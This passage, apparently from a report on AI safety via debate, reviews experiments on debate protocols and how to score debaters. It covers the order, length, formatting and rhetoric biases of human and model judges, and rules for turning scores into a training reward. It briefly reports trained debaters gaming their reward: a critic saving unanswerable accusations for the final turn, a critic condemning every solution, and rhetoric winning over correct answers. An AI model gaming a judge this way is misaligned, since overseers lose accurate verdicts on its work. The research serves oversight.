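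Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion but said that the method doesn't solve her original examples, where the problem was to tell a long, fragile, honest argument from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge by giving little credit to either, without telling them apart. That is the right priority if accepting a false argument is the greater danger, but it leaves some true conclusions without any argument that could win. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have sturdy arguments.

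### A first test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles. The questions were about long passages of text, and both players began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities match the judge's verdicts, and trained the prover after every fifth batch.

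The players didn't come close to what the theorem assumes. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. In a sample debate between slightly larger models, the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar trouble.

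Guan and Hou conclude that models don't automatically learn to follow the incentives in the theory, and they call this failure structural rather than a matter of model size. The experiment can't support the second claim. All the models were small, and the prover had at most 20 rounds of training in the main run and hardly changed. It never became good enough at the game to show whether the rewards would have made it honest. Guan and Hou themselves say that their results don't refute the theory.

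They also kept the debates short and planted no hidden flaws, so they didn't test obfuscation. They propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then training the prover against it, and only then trying long arguments with hard-to-find errors.

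## Scoring the analysis and the conclusion

The analysis score covers faults that can make a speech of little use to someone who has to decide, even if its claims are true and its reasoning is valid. These faults are arguing about a side issue, failing to weigh one's points against the other side's, ignoring the strongest objection and sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

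Theorists of argument have long had criteria that cover such faults. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed their work and sorted the criteria into three groups:

| Quality | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cogency | The premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it |
| Effectiveness | The argument persuades its audience |
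| Reasonableness | The argument helps to resolve the issue, in a way the audience can accept, and rebuts the objections its author could anticipate |

The scores for facts and logic cover most of cogency. Analysis is closest to reasonableness. Effectiveness depends partly on clear language, tone and emotional appeal. These are matters of style, and a false argument can have all of them.

The definition covers only the objections an author could anticipate, because nobody can answer every possible one. In a debate, the opponent raises objections, which makes it easier to judge whether the author has answered them, but the opponent may overlook the strongest one.

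Three annotators marked 304 short arguments from debate websites on each criterion, using a scale of 1 to 3. Rebutting objections was the rarest strength. By majority vote, 231 arguments got the lowest mark for it and only one, a case against banning plastic water bottles, got the highest.

The annotators also found this criterion hard to mark consistently. All three gave the same mark to 45% of the arguments. That was more than on any other criterion, but probably because nearly all the marks were low. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement; a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two annotators who agreed best reached only 0.27 for rebutting objections, compared with 0.50 for reasonableness as a whole. A later paper, *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), describes such marking as challenging even for experts, but reports that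 crowd workers do it comparably well.

Marks for the three qualities were also correlated, at 0.81 between cogency and effectiveness and 0.78 between cogency and reasonableness. This may be because good reasoning persuades people, or because annotators who liked an argument gave it higher marks for all three. If the second explanation is right, asking one judge for several marks adds less information than it seems to.

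### How debating competitions treat style

WUDC (2023), the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship, defines analysis as the reasons a speaker gives for thinking an argument is true and important. Judges give no separate marks for style, so clear and forceful delivery helps a speaker only if she gives reasons for her argument. Judges also ignore how many arguments she makes and how clever or original they are.

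WSDC's *Judge Training* (2023), written for the World Schools Debating Championships, allots 40% of the marks to content, 40% to style and 20% to strategy. Style includes pace, gestures and choice of words. Strategy includes finding the issues that matter, and a speaker can earn marks for that even if she analyses them poorly. The analysis score for an AI debate covers parts of both content and strategy. It should leave out style, though style can still sway a judge who tries to ignore it.

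Both competitions tell judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge and no opinion on the motion. WSDC also forbids judges to penalise a team for an argument it didn't make, or to repair an argument it made badly. If the teams agree on which issues matter most, the judge follows them. If they don't, she uses the reasons they gave for ranking one issue above another. She may rank the issues herself only if the teams gave no such reasons.

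These rules keep a contest fair, but under them neither Ada nor Ben would lose marks for the main fault in the screening debate, which is that neither weighs missed cases against false alarms. The judge would have to do that for them. A developer who wants debaters to learn to weigh evidence should penalise the omission. Even a judge who knows less than the debaters can do this, because she can see that a speech contains no comparison even if she may not be able to work out the right one herself.

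### Ninety-nine false alarms for each extra case

Among the 10,000 people, test B finds 5 more cases than test A and gives 495 more false alarms. So each extra case costs

495 / 5 = 99 extra false alarms.

If the tests are otherwise alike, B is better only if a missed case is worse than 99 false alarms. Neither debater says so. A better conclusion to the debate would be:

"Test B finds 5 more cases and gives 495 more false alarms, which is 99 for each extra case. B is the better choice if missing a case is worse than 99 false alarms, and A is better if it isn't. The data sheet doesn't show how bad a missed case or a false alarm is, so it isn't enough to decide between the tests."

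Suppose a false alarm costs the health service $100 in follow-up tests and a missed case costs $8,000 in later treatment. A missed case is as bad as 80 false alarms, and test A is better. If a missed case costs $15,000 instead, it is as bad as 150 false alarms, and test B is better. These dollar figures leave out the patients' fear and the risk of death, and people who agree on every figure in the data sheet may still disagree about how much those matter.

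With Ben's mistaken figure of 2% for test A, test B would give about 119 extra false alarms for each extra case it finds (594 / 5). His error would mislead only someone who thinks one missed case is as bad as 99 to 119 false alarms. The share of people who have the disease matters far more. If it were 10% instead of 1%, test B would find 50 more cases than test A and give 450 more false alarms, or 9 for each extra case.

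### A four-level marking scale

| Mark | What the speech does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no point that bears on the choice | "Test B is newer." |
| 1 | Makes a relevant point for one side but doesn't compare it with the best point for the other | Ada's speech and Ben's speech |
| 2 | Compares the main points on both sides, but ignores the strongest objection or draws a conclusion that doesn't fit the evidence | "Test B finds 5 more cases but gives 495 more false alarms, so test A is clearly better." |
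| 3 | Compares the points, answers the strongest objection and draws a conclusion that fits the evidence | The better conclusion above |

Ada and Ben both get 1 for analysis. The number of cases a test finds and the number of false alarms it gives are both relevant, but each debater mentions only the one that helps their side. Ada's invalid step and Ben's wrong percentage already lowered their scores for logic and facts, so those errors don't count again here. If the better conclusion had used Ben's 2% and arrived at 119 false alarms, it would still get 3 for analysis.

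The strongest objection to test A is that it leaves more sick people undiagnosed. The better conclusion addresses this by specifying how bad a missed case would have to be for the objection to succeed.

A debater can't earn a 3 just by ending every speech with "it depends". She has to name what the choice depends on, and she loses the mark if the evidence settles the matter. If test A found more cases and gave fewer false alarms, for example, "it depends" would be too weak a conclusion.

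Judges may also avoid the ends of a scale. Wachsmuth and colleagues first tried four levels, but their annotators rarely used the highest or the lowest, so they changed to three. Tying each level to something the judge can point to in the speech should reduce this problem, but a developer would have to test that by having several judges mark the same debates.

### Where model judges match people

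*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models as judges of whole speeches. The 631 opening speeches covered 76 topics and were each about 600 words long. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and the rest came from six automatic systems, including IBM's Project Debater and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how good an opening it was, and the models received much the same instructions.

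To compare the models with people, the researchers took pairs of human raters and replaced one member of each pair with a model. The best models' ratings matched the remaining person's as closely as another person's did, and sometimes more closely. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse, but size and general ability didn't guarantee a good judge. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ranked the speeches less like the human raters than other strong models did.

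The strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks, especially to machine-written ones. Qwen-72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, as people did. It gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. With a pass mark of 3, the average GPT-2 speech would pass with the human raters but fail with Qwen-72B. A developer can therefore use such a judge to pick the better of two speeches, but should check its marks against human ones before setting a threshold.

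The model's scores aren't necessarily wrong. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's speeches may have flowed well but contained weak arguments. If so, people may have given more credit for style and the model more for content. The experiment can't confirm this because each rater gave only one overall mark.

Five of the best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so this may be a preference the models share. The comparison may also favour GPT-4.1 because the human speeches are transcripts, which usually read less smoothly than written text.

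These were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may match people more closely. A larger limitation for scoring analysis is that an opening speech has no opponent to answer. The results show that models can recognise a generally good speech, but they don't show whether models can tell if a debater has dealt with the strongest objection.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A judge can check the strength of a conclusion more exactly if the debater gives it a probability and someone later finds out whether it was true. The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues applied to their judges, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the conclusion is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A debater who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the conclusion is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is false.

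Suppose a debater believes that a claim has a 70% chance of being true. The table shows what she can expect from stating different probabilities:

| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

She does best by stating what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The reason is that if she believes q and states p, her expected score is

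(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her statement affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q.

Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. Suppose a debater believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, and the score is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. Stating 70% would score 0.3 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false, for an expected score of 0.42. Stating 100% would lower the expected score to 0.30, so the debater would do better by claiming to be certain.

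In the screening debate, Ada might say that a patient who tests positive with test B is 95% likely to be sick, because B finds 95% of cases. Of the 887 patients who test positive, 95 are sick, or about 11%. Ada's average Brier score over all 887 would be 0.81, while a debater who said 11% would score 0.10.

The second term of the formula, q(1 − q), is larger for uncertain questions, so scores are comparable only between debaters who answered the same questions. A single score also means little, since a debater who rightly says 70% will still be wrong three times in ten. Some conclusions have no outcome to check. A developer can score a probability for "this patient is sick", but can't score one for "test B is the better choice" unless everyone first agrees on how bad a missed case is.

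### Two debaters who both expect to win

A debater that has to defend an assigned side can still report its confidence privately. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy questions over three rounds: opening, rebuttal and closing. Each side wrote its opening without seeing the other's, but could read all earlier speeches in later rounds. After each speech, the debater rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

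There were 60 debates in each of four versions. In one, different models faced each other. In the other three, each model faced a copy of itself:

| Version | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, also told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
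| Copies, with both sides' figures made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two debaters' confidence in winning should add up to 100% and average 50%, even when one debater is stronger or has the easier side. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both debaters finished more than 75% confident that they would win.

The Brier score can show how much the rise in confidence worsens the models' estimates, even without knowing who won. If both debaters are 73% confident of winning, the winner scores 0.07 and the loser 0.53, an average of 0.30. If both are 83% confident, the average is 0.36. Higher scores are worse, so the models' estimates became less accurate as they read the other side's arguments.

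Prasad and Nguyen's prompt may have raised the confidence figures, because they told the models to think of their confidence as a bet in dollars. In an even-odds bet, someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of winning maximises her average profit by betting all her money, so a large bet doesn't have to mean high confidence. But they also asked the models for their chance of winning, and the betting instruction doesn't easily explain why confidence kept rising.

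Human debaters are overconfident too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may estimate their chances more accurately.

One remedy was to tell each debater to think about why it would win and why its opponent could. With this instruction, confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. The analysis score also rewards considering the opponent's best case, so training for good analysis might improve confidence estimates too, but the study did not test this.

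The researchers had six AI judges assess the debates between different models. The criteria included the quality of the evidence, the validity of the logic, replies to the opponent's points and a comparison of each side's consequences. Different judges often picked different winners, and the same judge sometimes changed its verdict on the same debate, so the researchers had no reliable verdicts to check the debaters' confidence against. Detailed criteria don't guarantee consistent judging.

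### Questions with no agreed answer

On some questions, the best-supported conclusion is that neither side has won. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise this. Its No-Consensus benchmark contains about 900 questions from ten datasets, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems and personal taste. One question is whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends.

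Five models took on several roles. They answered the questions directly, compared two opposing answers, and gave opposing answers separate marks from 0 to 10. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy judged. The models could always stay neutral, by calling a question debatable, declaring a tie or giving equal marks. The table from *Arbiters of Ambivalence* for controversial public questions shows how often they did:

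| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two answers | Marking answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

A model that almost always calls these questions debatable will usually pick a side when it judges a debate. The number of ties depends more on the judge than on the debate. When the researchers used different models as debaters, each judge's tie rate hardly changed. Across the whole benchmark, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%.

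A judge can be right to pick a winner even when the question has no agreed answer, because one answer may still be more helpful, accurate and thorough. The instructions for comparing two answers included all three criteria. Requiring equal marks is also a strict test of neutrality, since a judge that treats a question as wide open may still give one side 8 and the other 7. Radharapu and colleagues add that people may disagree about which questions are really open, and that a developer may want a model to take a position on some disputed ones.

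A judge could avoid the confusion by giving two verdicts, one on who argued better and one on whether the evidence settles the question. In the screening debate, the judge would score the better conclusion above either original speech in the first verdict, and find in the second that the data sheet doesn't settle the choice.

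## How human and model judges go wrong, and what helps

A careful marking scheme is of little use if the judge's marks depend on who spoke first, how long a speech was or how expert it sounded. Experiments from 2026 measured such errors in people and in models. There is much less evidence that the usual remedies work.

### Slanted rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate regardless of who is right. Two language models debated who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. One accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. Both had to stick to the story's facts.

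Each of the four stories had one plain debate and sixteen slanted ones, for 68 debates in total. In a slanted debate, one side either kept returning to its first point, used fallacies, used jargon or spoke at greater length. Each kind of rhetoric appeared in two versions on the culprit's side and two on the innocent suspect's side, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

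The 369 participants each read one debate, without seeing the story, and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit:

| Side with slanted rhetoric | Participants | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker did 17.2 points better when the slant was on their side than when it was on the other speaker's. Half of this difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the slanted side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone because only about 75 people saw each kind.

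The average effect of 8.6 points may not apply equally to both speakers. Compared with the plain debates, slanted rhetoric helped the second speaker by 21 points and seems to have hurt the first speaker by 4. Only 72 people read the plain debates, so this difference could be chance.

Liu and colleagues also screened the slanted debates before showing them to anyone. Six models judged each debate, and they kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The result is therefore an estimate for rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary slanted speeches would probably have less effect.

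When the researchers slanted one side, they also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain debate, so nobody pointed out fallacies or explained the jargon. The experiment shows that such rhetoric can sway people, but not how much of its effect a good opponent could undo.

Participants were right just over 51% of the time in both the plain and the slanted debates. The rhetoric didn't lower their average accuracy, because it helped the right side as often as the wrong one. It would still matter in training, since a debater could earn its reward with better rhetoric instead of a better answer.

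About 30% of people who read a slanted debate could say afterwards which side was slanted. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit, presumably because distrusting a slanted speech is a mistake when the speaker is right. Neither confidence, debating experience nor familiarity with that kind of rhetoric protected people from it.

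### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study had to rely on what the debaters told them about the story, but the judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could see the whole problem and check the answer itself. The proposer and critic were copies of one model that was stronger than the judge, and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

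Accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. If 608 of 1,000 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time without checking anything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is

2 × times the judge gave the verdict rightly / (times the judge gave it + times it was the right verdict).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge that approves everything gets 2 × 608 / (1,000 + 608) = 0.76 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

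The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in hundredths of macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking, among the verdicts it got right:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
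| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first pair has two figures because a simpler judge prompt improved consultancy and left debate about the same. In the three successful pairs, debate made the judge 7 to 10 points less likely to approve a wrong solution, which is the more useful improvement for training, and hardly changed how often it rejected a right one.

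Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone.
- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without working through it. These weaknesses occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic, or a judge that works through objections, would be enough on its own. Five pairs are also too few to support a general rule. But a developer can test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a debate.

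*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), makes the judges' checking look less impressive. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view. The table above can't rule this out, because it covers only verdicts the judge got right. The critic and judge also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

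The post adds mathematics problems, with a further comparison in which the judge reads only the solution:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate scored higher than consultancy with all three pairs, but it beat the solution alone, a tougher comparison, only with the strongest pair. With the other two, debate mainly limited the harm done by a one-sided defence. On programming and puzzles, debate scored 15 to 19 points above the solution alone with the three successful pairs.

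Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the original experiments. In the successful pairs, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found that one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn ones. A developer who needs only a single verdict can skip the later speeches. Rebuttals could still matter in training, where the prospect of a reply might discourage a debater from lying.

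### Is it still a debate?

A commenter on the forum post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often, so debate might look better just because consultancy makes judges approve more often. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose. It rose by about 11 points for the Gemini and Claude pairs on puzzles, and the larger Qwen pair gained 7.6 points on programming but only 2.5 on mathematics. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from using macro-F1, though its size depends on the measure.

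The other objection was that the format isn't adversarial. The critic thinks privately about whether the solution is right, then takes the side it believes, and both debaters can read its reasons. The commenter said this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with some help from another model. Oversight researchers need to know what happens when a debater tries to win with a false claim.

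The researchers agreed that their format is collaborative. They chose it because an assistant normally argues for an answer it believes, which makes open consultancy a fairer comparison. They plan to train models in both this format and a zero-sum one. Under their proposed scoring for the collaborative format, debaters win or lose points when they disagree. When they agree, they get nothing if they are right and both lose points if they are wrong.

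The reply explains the choice, but the objection still stands. These critics weren't rewarded for winning, and they mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing flaws. Training can change that, as it did for the critic that learned to condemn every solution. The gains show that an honest, capable critic helps some judges, but not that debate keeps dishonest models in check.

### Order, and judging both ways round

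A simple test for order bias is to show a judge the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this test on 21 models in March and April 2026. A judge with no order bias would pick each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, while GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.

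An average near 50% can hide verdicts that change with the order of the answers, because a judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. For the median model, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts on ordinary chatbot replies and 17% on harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on the harder questions than on the ordinary replies.

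Asking the judge again in the same order doesn't reveal order bias. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, yet it had the largest order bias of the models tested. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so they may do better with it on.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a smaller preference for one position using a different test. It showed five models from 2024 and 2025 two identical answers and let them declare a tie. The preference was at most 0.04, where 1 means always choosing the same position. This test is easier than choosing between two different answers, because a tie is the obvious verdict when the answers are identical.

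People may have a stronger order bias. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 63% of participants found the culprit when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% did when that side spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same order in every version, so the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier for people. In the plain debates, the six screening models did worse on those two stories (5 of 12 verdicts right) than on the other two (8 of 12), but that could reflect an order bias of their own.

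The usual remedy is to judge the speeches in both orders and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. If a judge prefers Ada when her speech comes first and Ben when his does, we can't learn from that preference whose arguments were better, so the result is a tie.

Soumik's tests give this remedy only modest support. On its own, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary chatbot replies by 4.7 points, but that gain was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. None of the other four judges improved significantly. The tests counted a tie as a mistake when people preferred one of the answers. Swapping is good at finding untrustworthy verdicts, but someone still has to decide those cases, which are about one in six for a judge that changes 17% of its verdicts.

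Swapping the order is harder with debates than with separate answers. If Ben's speech replies to Ada's, the judge can't sensibly read his first. The developer has to run a new debate with Ben opening, and the verdict may change because the arguments have changed. Swapping works better for opening speeches that the debaters wrote independently.

### Length, formatting and word limits

Soumik also paired answers with versions of themselves that were nearly three times as long but had the same content, and plain text with the same text in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). The right verdict was always a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other one:

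| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three model judges preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Formatting affected most of the judges more than padding did. Two people who compared 30 of the formatted pairs preferred the markdown version only 57% of the time, so the models' preference goes well beyond any gain in readability. A program could remove the formatting before the judge reads a debate.

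Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict stayed below 0.011, even for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which clearly favoured padding in Soumik's test. This is probably because they used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length. Soumik's test used only 50 pairs, but it isolates length. That makes it more relevant to debate, where a debater in training could learn that padding helps it win. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogues, reports length bias in both model judges and people, at 17.3% and 12.9% respectively.

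Long arguments can also be harder to judge. According to *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models that ranked arguments from real debates did best on short arguments and struggled with long ones when they had only basic instructions. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced both this difference and the effect of an argument's position in the debate.

The evidence for word limits is indirect. Equal limits remove the difference in length that some judges reward, but they could also cut useful content. The longer speeches in Liu and colleagues' study contained an extra relevant reason, so they may have deserved some of their 11-point advantage, if it is real.

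Developers should announce a length limit before the debaters write, so that no one loses because their conclusion was cut off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead suggests cutting responses to a fixed length before judging. But when Soumik cut answers short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The limit also has to leave room for corrections, since Ben needs several sentences to explain what is wrong with Ada's one-sentence misreading of her percentages.

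### Closing statements at the same time

When debaters take turns, the last speaker can make a claim that nobody gets to answer. In the July 2026 training runs, the critic learned to save its accusations for the final turn. The researchers then proposed simultaneous closing statements but hadn't yet tried them. Elasky and colleagues had both sides write each round of rebuttals at the same time, but they didn't compare this with alternating turns, so their results don't show whether it helped.

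Simultaneous statements don't remove order bias, because the judge still has to read one before the other. In those debates, the critic's always came second. But they do make the bias easier to correct, because neither closing statement replies to the other and a developer can swap their order without rerunning the debate.

Leaving out the closing statements altogether would be cheaper, and the finding that rebuttals add nothing supports this at least for single verdicts.

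### One criterion per reading

Judges often let their opinion of one quality affect their marks for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge who has just confirmed both of Ada's percentages may be less strict with her logic. To prevent this, the judge can score facts, logic and analysis in separate readings of the debate, without seeing the earlier marks.

Model judges have a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve of them on student essays. The leftover correlation between marks for different qualities averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. It is unclear whether this is worse than in people. The correlation was higher than the pooled human figure of 0.15 in the main comparison, but on two other sets of essays, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters. Such figures also change a lot with the method of calibration,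 according to the audit.

There is less evidence that separate readings solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its model judges one criterion at a time in its main runs, following a recommendation in earlier work. Soumik tested a prompt that combined five criteria, step-by-step reasoning and swapped order. The prompt raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no significant gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The judges marked all five criteria in one reading, so the test doesn't show whether separating them helps. It gives some support for explicit criteria, though step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points.

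For human judges, Liu and colleagues suggest assessing the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner, but they haven't tested this either. Their finding about physical evidence is less encouraging than it looks. Participants who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but nearly all of the first group had read one of the two easier stories. They did better than the other readers of one of these stories (85% against 25%) and worse than the other readers of the second (63% against 76%).

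Scoring three criteria separately, each in two orders, also takes six readings per debate, so a developer should first check on a sample of debates whether the marks differ from those of a single reading.

### Tools that check for the judge

Tools can do some of the checking that Elasky and colleagues found missing in weaker judges. When those judges did check a solution, they sometimes made elementary arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator would prevent. On a programming problem, the judge could run the critic's counterexample instead of predicting the result. In Arcadia Alignment's debate about the random walk, a short simulation would have shown that both the proposer and the critic had the wrong number.

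There is less evidence from actual debates than these examples suggest. The quotation checkers in earlier experiments made it impossible to invent a passage, but both debate and consultancy used them, so nobody measured how much they helped. The formal logic prover raised the accuracy of a vote on syllogisms by only about one point. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which debate, combined with retrieving and cross-checking evidence, improved misinformation detection.

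Elasky and colleagues also tried to get judges to check more through instructions alone. Their prompts told judges to solve the problem themselves first and to work through difficult test cases one by one. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs still checked less themselves once a critic had spoken, so a developer may need to run the tool automatically and show the judge the result.

Even then, someone has to choose the right check. Looking up Ada's two percentages on the data sheet would confirm both, but her mistake appears only when the tool calculates what share of each test's positive results are correct.

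## Combining the scores and using them as a reward

A judge who scores facts, logic and analysis separately gives each debater three scores. Naming a winner or setting a reward requires a single score, and in the screening debate, who wins depends on how the three are combined.

The analysis scale runs from 0 to 3, so each level first needs a value. Here level 1, which Ada and Ben both reached, counts as 0.25. Even spacing would give it a third, but making one relevant point is easier than moving up to the higher levels.

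| | Facts | Validity | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

### Four rules and two winners

| Rule | Ada | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.42 | 0.58 | Ben |
| Average that counts facts four times | 0.71 | 0.54 | Ada |
| Multiply the three scores | 0 | 0.125 | Ben |
| Any false claim loses | No false claim | One false claim | Ada |

An average is reasonable if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and the weights determine how many points in one area offset a point in another. Ada is half a point ahead on facts and a full point behind on validity, so she wins once facts count more than twice as much as validity. A heavy weight on facts would suit readers who want to reuse the figures and draw their own conclusions.

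Multiplying the scores makes sense if a speech is worthless without all three qualities. Ada's invalid step gives her a 0 despite her perfect facts, the same score as a debater who got everything wrong.

The rule against false claims suits debates where one wrong statement, such as a wrong drug dose, could do serious harm. But it treats minor and serious errors alike, and it magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a speech with ten true claims will lose 40% of the time. Debaters trained under this rule would learn to claim very little.

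The better conclusion that neither debater gave would earn full marks for everything, so no rule would rank Ada or Ben above it. The choice of rule matters when debaters have different strengths. For a verdict, the developer should therefore fix the rule before anyone reads the debate, or a judge could pick the weights that make a favourite win. Feedback to the debaters doesn't need a rule, because Ada learns more from her three separate scores, and from seeing which step led to the 0, than from an average of 0.42.

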